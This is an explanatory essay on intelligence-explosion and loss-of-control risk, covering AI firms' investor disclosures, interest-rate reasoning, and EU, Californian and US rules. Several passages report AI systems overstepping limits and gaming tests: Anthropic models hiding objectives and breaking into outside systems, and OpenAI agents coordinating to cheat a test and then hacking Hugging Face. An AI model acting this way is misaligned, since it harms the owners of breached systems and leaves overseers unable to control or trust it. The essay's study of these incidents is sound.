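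None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities. The full breakdown of harms to society also has no entries for AI pursuing its own goals that conflict with human values, or for people losing their autonomy to AI. The sample included Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind was founded to build AGI. The technology companies tended to attribute possible harm to others. Meta, for example, warned that it might not have "control over the practices of third parties" who use AI.

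Ordinary companies therefore seldom, if ever, mentioned superintelligence or loss of control in their reports for 2024. The sample is too small for a stronger conclusion. If 5% of companies had mentioned these dangers, a random sample of 40 reports would still contain no mention of them about one time in eight. The reports came out before the AI models of late 2025 and 2026, so some companies may have added such warnings since.

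Companies that didn't mention superintelligence to investors may still have thought the danger was real. A superintelligent machine that killed everyone would ruin every company, so a warning from a supermarket chain would not help an investor decide whether to buy its shares or another company's. The SEC also asks companies to disclose the risks specific to them. A company trying to build such a machine has much more reason to mention the danger.

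### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the earlier prospectus from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the length of companies' risk factors. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public and 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. According to Mills, no company in modern history had warned of such existential dangers before Anthropic. The content of the warnings therefore matters more than their length, since Quantinuum wrote almost three-quarters as much as Anthropic without mentioning the end of humanity.

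The best-known warning is that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization". Anthropic also warns that increasingly autonomous systems could take large-scale harmful actions without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

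Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

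These events are directly relevant to loss of control. A company would rather not publish such details, so they reveal more about Anthropic's models than the sentence about humanity does.

### Self-improvement as a danger and a business need

*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, lists recursive self-improvement among the safety risks in Anthropic's prospectus, alongside weapons development and cyberattacks. Nolan quotes a passage that explains part of the problem. Anthropic increasingly relies on its models for research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. People may not notice the flaws if they also rely on the model to look for them.

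The prospectus also presents self-improvement as something the business needs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic therefore tells investors about two compatible risks, that self-improving AI could cause great harm and that being slow to develop it could ruin the company.

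Together, these statements describe the race from the previous section, in which each company presses ahead because it expects the others to. Anthropic also concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will not slow down on its own.

Anthropic revised the prospectus twice in the next two weeks. On 2 November it added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold of twice the earlier pace (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

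The revision of 10 November moved the risk of misaligned models to the top of the list. *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026), which compares the two versions, presents this as a change from warning about what might happen to reporting what had happened. But Mills had already described the break-ins when the first version came out in October, so the main change was that investors would now read about them first.

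梁 also reports a change of vocabulary. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order does not apply to Anthropic, but the company replaced many uses of "AI" anyway, such as changing "agentic AI" to "agentic SI", and told investors that it uses the terms interchangeably. If other companies do the same, a search for "superintelligence" in their filings will mostly return references to ordinary software.

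### Caution, conviction or salesmanship

Legal caution explains much of the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher who had just left Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to the website The State of AI, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

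After that, leaving extinction out of the company's disclosures to investors would have been reckless. A shareholder could have quoted Hubinger in court and asked why the company had told the public about the danger but not its investors. The legal threat comes from events short of extinction, such as an accident that frightens customers or leads a government to ban a product.

Anthropic's warnings to investors are at least consistent with what its leaders say elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the company was warning of catastrophe long before it had to write a prospectus. Caution toward investors does not explain why its employees believed AI could be catastrophic in the first place.

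Mowshowitz complains that these disclosures are much too mild. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and he concludes that the company wants to look as normal as possible while claiming a grand mission. If Amodei's estimate of one chance in four represents the company's view, he is right that "could pose" understates the risk. Companies also use "could" for ordinary risks such as the departure of a senior manager, so few investors would guess that it might mean a probability that high.

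Other critics think Anthropic exaggerates, and have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The founders' letter in the prospectus gives them some support, since its statement that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" is praise as well as a warning. It is harder to see how Anthropic would attract customers by admitting that its models broke into other people's computers or that it is getting worse at checking whether they are aligned.

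SpaceX's shorter list is weak evidence that the law didn't force Anthropic to mention extinction, because most of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, and it had no head of alignment telling the public that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI would be a better comparison, because Altman signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI has filed only confidentially so far, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list its shares next year. If OpenAI leaves extinction out of its public prospectus, Anthropic's decision to include it will seem more likely to reflect conviction than a legal requirement.

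The most reasonable interpretation for now is that Anthropic believes the danger is real and its lawyers chose the wording. The prospectus is good evidence that the company takes loss of control seriously, but poor evidence of how likely an intelligence explosion is, because a risk factor doesn't include a probability and even a very small one would justify listing it.

### What the money suggests

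Anthropic's spending is a stronger sign of what it expects. Rijo reports that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments would take all of its revenue for 13 years. It can cancel some of these contracts, but not most of the total. A company would not commit to this much unless it expected to grow very quickly, but it could expect that growth from selling useful software, without any belief in superintelligence.

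Investors did not seem frightened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported a price range of $70 to $78 a share. A week later, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, expected a final price at or above the top of that range.

Buyers could have believed the warning in Anthropic's prospectus and still bought the shares. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone gains nothing by swapping Anthropic's shares for a supermarket's, because both would be worthless in that case. In the other 90% of cases, Anthropic might do extremely well. The share price is therefore weak evidence of how much investors fear extinction.

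That fear should instead affect the choice between saving and spending. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish based a test on this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have little reason to save for then, and neither do people who expect to be fabulously rich. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer a high real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, to persuade anyone to lend. A standard approximation is:

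r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

The table uses a ρ of 1% and a γ of 1. Its middle row is based on a 10% chance of extinction within a decade (about 1.05% a year), the bottom of Hubinger's range.

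| What people expect | δ | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth and no extinction | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth and a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | 1.05% | 2% | about 4% |
| Explosive growth and no extinction | 0 | 30% | 31% |

In 2025, the US government's inflation-linked bonds paid a real rate of roughly 2% over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. These rates are far below 31%, so bond investors as a group did not expect explosive growth soon. Different values of γ would not change this conclusion, since 30% growth still gives a rate of 16% if γ is 0.5.

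The test is much worse at detecting fear of extinction. Even Hubinger's alarming estimate adds only about one percentage point to the interest rate, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates that much.

Interest rates are a poor way to detect explosive growth that investors consider possible but unlikely. Take a bond that pays $1 in 30 years. If growth stays at 2%, the bond is worth 41 cents today. If growth jumps to 30% after 20 years, it is worth only 2.5 cents, because by then people will be so rich that they hardly need the dollar. An investor who gives the jump a 10% chance would pay about 37 cents, which raises the yearly interest rate from 3% to just 3.3%. With a 50% chance, the rate would be 5.1%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not give explosive growth a 50% chance, but they are compatible with a 10% chance.

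A more basic objection is that investors may be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anybody who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise. The bet could pay off before the AI arrived, as soon as other investors came to agree. This is a fair reply, but such a bet can lose money for years before it succeeds. Someone who expects a sudden extinction that nobody else sees coming has no reason to make the bet, since there would be no time to spend the winnings.

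The formula also treats everyone as one person with one income. If AI made the owners of a few companies rich while other people feared for their jobs, those people might save more, which would push interest rates down. An intelligence explosion also might not raise consumption much at first. A system that made great discoveries in mathematics and software would not change bond yields until it changed what people could buy.

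Even a sharp rise in rates would be difficult to interpret. Companies can raise rates just by borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, whatever those data centres later produce. The formula also adds δ and γg, so the rate would rise whether people expected AI to kill them or to make them rich.

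## How governments and regulators handle the idea

Governments cannot forbid, license or punish something that nobody has defined, whereas investors can bet on a one-in-ten chance of an intelligence explosion without agreeing on what would count as one. In 2016 and 2017, officials in Washington and politicians in Strasbourg considered whether machines might surpass people, then chose to focus on other issues. The laws that followed deal with narrower dangers, such as a model that its developer can no longer shut down, or one that helps somebody kill more than 50 people.

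### Two early answers

The US government discussed the singularity by name in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the report in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. The report summarizes Good's argument fairly and treats "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as two names for the same event. In the darkest version it describes, people lose control of their destiny at best and die out at worst. A footnote adds that explosive growth is far from certain and that machines might instead keep improving gradually after they surpass people.

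The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter said human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years, or before 2036. If Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive within two to three years, it will come seven or eight years before that date.

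Obama told Wired that most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) recounts that he had also told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats.

The council's other reason, which does not depend on timing, was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. In its view, officials should in either case deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes and fund research on the later ones. If that is right, officials can set policy without estimating how likely an intelligence explosion is.

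The argument works only while the best policies are the same whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Suppose a government is considering a rule that no AI system may train its own successor without human approval. If no explosion is coming, the rule loses 1 unit of progress. If one is coming, the rule prevents 100 units of damage. If p is the probability of an explosion, the rule is worth having when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means p above about 1%. The numbers are invented, but the case for any such rule depends on how likely an explosion is. In 2016 no AI system could do much of the work of designing another, so the rule would have had nothing to govern and the council's advice was sensible. The advice is much less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it.

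Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). She warned that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared for this, she thought, it could threaten humanity's ability to control what it had made and perhaps even "the survival of the species". She also saw potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity".

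The legal affairs committee cut both passages. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (January 2017) retained only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The full Parliament kept this wording in the resolution it adopted in February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The sentence is hard to object to because it gives no date or consequence.

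The committee was less dismissive than these cuts suggest. It added to the resolution's general principles a demand that people keep control of intelligent machines "at all times". Delvaux had wanted research programmes with short-term checks on their results, and the committee asked for research into long-term risks too. But the resolution only asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to make proposals. Parliament thought it appropriate to start with civil liability, or who pays when a robot causes harm. Courts could already handle such claims under the existing rules on defective products, which required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

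### How Europe defines loss of control

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, pose a "systemic risk". The risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as AI improves, so nobody has to decide when a model has become superintelligent. The risk must also be able to spread on a large scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, rights or society.

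Lawmakers described the risks they had in mind in recital 110 of the EU AI Act, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. The text, which the European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the danger that models might copy themselves or train other models, alongside chemical weapons, cyberattacks, biased decisions and disinformation. The largest disaster in the recital is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", and there is no mention of extinction.

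"Training other models" is an odd danger to list without explanation, since AI companies routinely use one model to help train another. A recital can be that loose, but a company that wants to comply needs more detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, provides some. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Signatories can use it to show that they are obeying the Act, while other companies have to show this in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

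Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The experts define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They list possible causes, including deception, power-seeking, self-replication, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Good's mechanism therefore appears in European rules, but only as one possible cause of loss of control, and an intelligence explosion that people could direct and stop at every stage would not meet the definition.

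The "or" in the definition makes it unclear whether people have lost control once they can't do one of the three things, or only once they can't do any of them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had evidently failed to direct them reliably but could still shut them down, so it had lost control only under the first reading. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, complains that policymakers have to act on loss of control without an "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means, even though the term also appears in California law and a US Senate bill.

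The code is clearer about what companies must report. A signatory has two days to tell the EU's AI Office if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, out of secure storage, so a company must report this within five days even if nobody is hurt.

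These deadlines are short, but the rest of the process is slow compared with the pace some companies expect. The experts consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model tests. If a company were making a year's usual progress in ten weeks, it would make almost five months' usual progress in those four weeks. A final incident report is due within 60 days of resolving the problem, and the company could make about ten months' usual progress in that time.

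The Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, and 3% of that is about $2 billion.

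The Commission has more authority than it has the capacity to use. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

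The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Whether or not the AI Office uses the term "intelligence explosion", it now reviews the automation of AI research, the process that could lead to one.

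Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The objection is strong, because if a company underestimates its model, the company is also the main source of the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

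### California's threshold of 50 people

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Lawmakers defined its central term, "catastrophic risk", numerically.

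In the law's own text, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains:

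- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both the harm and the conduct, which summaries sometimes omit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four separate items, which wrongly implies that a model that evaded control would be a catastrophic risk even if it could never hurt anyone. It also gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, but the definition requires more than 50 unless the property damage is large enough.

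The threshold excludes some things that many people would call catastrophic. Ten unrelated accidents caused by a model, each killing ten people, would not count because no single incident would have killed more than 50. A slow loss of human influence over the economy would not count either, because it would not be an incident. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lawmakers also left out harm from information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and cases where the model made no material contribution.

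The definition is broad in one respect, because a developer can have a duty to deal with a model that has never harmed anyone if the model could foreseeably cause a large enough disaster. It is unclear how likely the disaster has to be. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity would surely be material if it were about one company's model, but it covers the whole industry over many years, so a prosecutor could not simply quote it against Anthropic.

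The main duties apply to large developers. According to the California Legislature's summary, they must write, publish and implement a framework that describes how they handle these dangers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

The word "implement" gives companies' promises legal weight. If a developer announces that it will add safeguards once its models reach a capability threshold, it has to add them. But the developer also chooses the threshold and can change it. Anthropic dropped one of its most demanding safety promises in February 2026.

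New York's RAISE Act originally had a stricter test of causation than California's law. When the Future of Privacy Forum compared the two, the New York bill covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a court read "probable" in its everyday sense of more likely than not, a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster could fall under California's definition but not New York's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

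### Bills in Washington

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is unusual among the approaches Congress has considered because it names superintelligence as well as loss of control. The word "superintelligence" has become less useful to lawmakers since President Trump's order on renaming AI, because it could now refer either to a machine far beyond human ability or to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts tax returns.

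The proposals of 2026 rely on ordinary regulatory tools. In June the representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. As the headline suggests, much of the anger was about the plan to suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which would probably include the main parts of SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group worried the federal rules did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

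The FRONTIER Act, which appeared in July, could become the first comprehensive national system for overseeing frontier AI, as Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

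A duty of care, an old legal idea, requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm it could foresee. A court can compare what the company did with what a careful company would have done, but this comparison is harder when only a handful of companies develop advanced AI. If all of them let AI systems design their successors with little supervision, each could argue that it was as careful as its competitors.

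Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. The bills may have a better chance in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes.

### A standard for everything but the singularity

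Technical standards are another way to govern AI, and laws and contracts often rely on them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates standards in the United States. ANSI's *What Is the AI Singularity?* defines the singularity as a theoretical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself without human intervention. This definition combines two events that could happen years apart. AI might begin improving itself while it is still worse than people at most things, or it might surpass people while still needing human engineers to improve it.

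ANSI concedes that no standard is specifically about the singularity. It recommends international standards on managing AI in an organization, assessing risk, terminology and describing machine-learning systems. A company could use the risk standard to examine recursive self-improvement, since it can be used to identify, assess, treat and monitor almost any danger. But such guidance describes a good process and would not set a limit on how much self-improvement is acceptable.

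ANSI also sells these standards, which gives it a reason to present them as the answer. Its description of current AI is out of date. It classes large language models as "narrow AI", meaning AI designed for a specific task, although a single model can now prove theorems, write software and draft contracts. Anyone who relied on this description would think AGI is further away than it is.

### A model that designs its successor

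The European and Californian rules differ in what sets them off and what they ask companies to do.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Systemic risk | Loss of control | Catastrophic risk |
| Trigger | A general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones | A model of this kind whose developer has signed the code | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
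| Evidence required | Actual or reasonably foreseeable harm that could spread widely | Tests and scenarios showing whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Duty | Assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents | Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and document this for the AI Office | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of internal risk assessments |

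Suppose that a model inside a company's laboratory designs and trains a more capable successor without essential human help. People can still switch off both models, neither model leaves the laboratory, and nobody gets hurt. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and many people would see it as the most important event in the history of technology.

Under SB 53, a model designing its successor would not be a catastrophic risk by itself, because this isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers and needn't lead to a disaster. A large developer would still have to assess whether using such a model internally could foreseeably lead to one. If it found that the successor might evade control and attack a power grid, for example, it would have to send the state a summary of the assessment. If it honestly found no such danger, it could continue using the model.

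The European code deals more directly with an AI system building its successor. Signatories have to treat a model's ability to improve itself, or to automate AI research, as a possible source of risk. They also have to protect unreleased models from theft, and the code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as employees. But the reporting deadlines would not apply to a successor that had not caused an incident. The AI Act's duties also depend on companies placing models on the EU market, so a successor that stays in the laboratory may fall outside them, even while it is building a model that will later be sold.

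The case would become reportable if the successor copied its weights to an outside server. A signatory would then have five days to tell the AI Office, even though nobody had been hurt. California's threshold would still require a foreseeable route to mass casualties or enormous damage.

The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models might not help in time either. If officials could use it only when a company was about to release a model, they could not block the company's best systems if it kept them for internal use. Requiring approval before training would cover those systems, but officials would then have to judge a model that did not exist yet.

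None of these definitions depends on how fast AI is improving. A company could make a year's usual progress in ten weeks and pass its own threshold for automated research, and this alone would not violate the Act or California's SB 53. The company would violate SB 53 if it then failed to implement the safeguards in its published framework.

### What a court would need

A law that simply prohibited companies from causing a technological singularity would be almost impossible to enforce. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to write about incidents and copied weights instead, even if an intelligence explosion may be starting.

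A judge would first need a test that people could apply now. By definition, the singularity is followed by change that people can't follow or control, so waiting until it had clearly happened would leave nobody able to enforce the judgement. Acting earlier means agreeing on warning signs. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five for telling a singularity from ordinary technological progress:

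- Forecasts of AI performance start to fail abruptly in many fields.
- AI systems materially improve their own training, testing or deployment without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- Labour markets, schools and the law have months rather than years to adapt.

These are reasonable things for a government to watch, and Makrehchi is right that the evidence can point in different directions at once. But most of them would make poor legal rules, because a law has to identify who must act. If AI overwhelms the labour market within months, thousands of companies will have built, bought and used the systems responsible. SB 53 names the developer of a frontier model, and the AI Act names the company that provides one.

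Only the sign about self-improvement could easily become a duty for a particular company, because investigators could examine who designed a model and who approved it. Even that duty would need a definition of "materially", since hardly anyone would want to outlaw useful but small gains like the 1% saving in training time that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve achieved.

Finally, a court needs proof that somebody broke the rule. In the simple growth model, an explosion happens only if the exponent p is above 1, and early data can hardly distinguish a value just above 1 from one just below it. A prosecutor who charged a company with starting an explosion would have to prove that p was above 1, while the company's expert would only have to suggest a different way of measuring capability to cast doubt on that. It is much easier to prove that a model's weights left a secure server or that a company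 never sent in a report.

Makrehchi argues that writing, printing, industry and nuclear weapons all brought rapid change that institutions eventually learned to govern. These examples are encouraging, but the law had decades to catch up with printing and industry. They are therefore weak evidence that institutions could govern AI if it improves faster than lawmakers can write rules, which is the possibility in dispute. Makrehchi partly concedes this by saying that oversight of AI has to work at "software speed".

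Narrow definitions lead officials to focus on what a single model might do in a single incident, and to overlook a series of models that each pass their tests while the intervals between them shrink. A government could keep its rules legally precise and still monitor the series by requiring companies to report how fast their models are improving and how much of the development work AI does. Each company would know what it had to report, and officials could compare the figures and easily prove that a report was missing.

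## Near-term and long-term risk: what the distinction separates

European lawmakers put biased decisions and loss of control on the same list of systemic risks, but in public debate people usually call the first a near-term risk and the second a long-term one. People often use these labels to convey more than timing, such as how bad the harm would be or how good the evidence for it is.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses definitions of near-term and long-term AI from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk. Near-term AI already exists or is under active development with a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls in between. Baum classified AI systems rather than harms, so near-term AI could still contribute to a disaster decades from now. The categories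 can also overlap, because if Hassabis is right that AGI is only two or three years away, the companies building it are working on something that is both near-term and long-term.

### Six differences under two labels

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine at least six differences: when a harm happens, how certain it is, how severe it is, whom it hurts, how it comes about, and what evidence there is for it.

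| | Biased hiring tool | AI-aided fraud | AI-aided biological attack | Loss of control to a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Now | Now | Possibly soon | Unknown |
| Certainty | It happens already | It happens already | Depends on whether somebody tries and whether AI helps enough | Experts disagree about whether it can happen at all |
| Severity | Lost jobs and income | Anything from a small loss to ruin | A few deaths to millions | Up to human extinction |
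| Who is hurt | Applicants from groups the tool disfavours | Anyone with money to steal | Anyone who catches the disease | Everyone, including future generations |
| How it comes about | Bad data or design | A criminal uses AI as a tool | An attacker uses AI as a tool | AI pursues goals that people did not intend and cannot stop |
| Evidence | Audits and hiring records | Police and bank records | Tests of how much AI helps, and past attacks without AI | Theory, laboratory tests and smaller incidents |

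The hiring tool fits the near-term label in every row, and the superintelligence fits the long-term one. Because all six differences line up in these two cases, people who argue only about them can easily mistake the six for a single difference. The middle cases fit the labels less neatly. Fraud and a biological attack both involve a person using AI to do harm, so teaching AI models to refuse criminal requests might help against both, yet fraud happens every day and the attack may never happen. Sorting by cause would also group the hiring tool with the superintelligence, because neither requires anyone to intend harm.

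Even within a single case, it matters whose harm one counts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. One expert wanted a separate category for the people an AI service is used on. A bank that uses a biased tool faces some risk, but a person it refuses a loan is much more exposed and never chose to use the tool.

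Severity can mean the harm to each victim or the total harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1% of 20 million applicants, it harms 200,000 people, though many of them will find other jobs. Another expert in the study was certain that AI discrimination would do at least "substantial" harm within five years and saw a 30% chance of "severe" harm, such as the exclusion of entire groups from jobs, housing or health care.

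Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that severe harms can deserve attention even when they are unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected eight million deaths. But nobody can measure that chance the way an auditor measures a hiring tool's error rate. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 80,000. So people who agree about how bad extinction would be can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

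Estimates of when a risk will arrive are less stable than they look. In late 2025, one of the experts thought that by 2030 the best models might complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own, and that they could then mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. About a year later, METR estimated from its tests that the best models could already complete tasks of roughly a working week, at least when the tasks were easy to check. A risk that had seemed likely around the end of the decade was now much closer, but its cause and possible victims had not changed.

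### A present harm of the long-term kind

The OpenAI models that escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test of how well they could exploit software weaknesses. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The attack was larger than first reported. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated it, and Jackson and Ford (2026) summarize the findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. About 1,200 AI agents, each in a separate test environment, had coordinated to cheat, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to spot this kind of activity, the earliest in late May.

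The incident was plainly near-term by date, certainty and severity, since it had already happened, had a known victim and did limited immediate damage. But nobody had told these models to attack Hugging Face, and the way the attack came about matches the warnings about long-term risk. Researchers had worried for years that a capable AI system might pursue its goal by means its makers never intended, and get past the barriers around it.

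The Hugging Face breach gives people who worry about loss of control a real case with records that investigators can examine, which they had mostly lacked. It does not show that a superintelligence would want to escape, or that it would escape in the same way. The models were pursuing a better test score, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that such models are especially capable of complex attacks when developers remove their safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the products that customers use, though AI companies run the versions without safeguards in their own laboratories.

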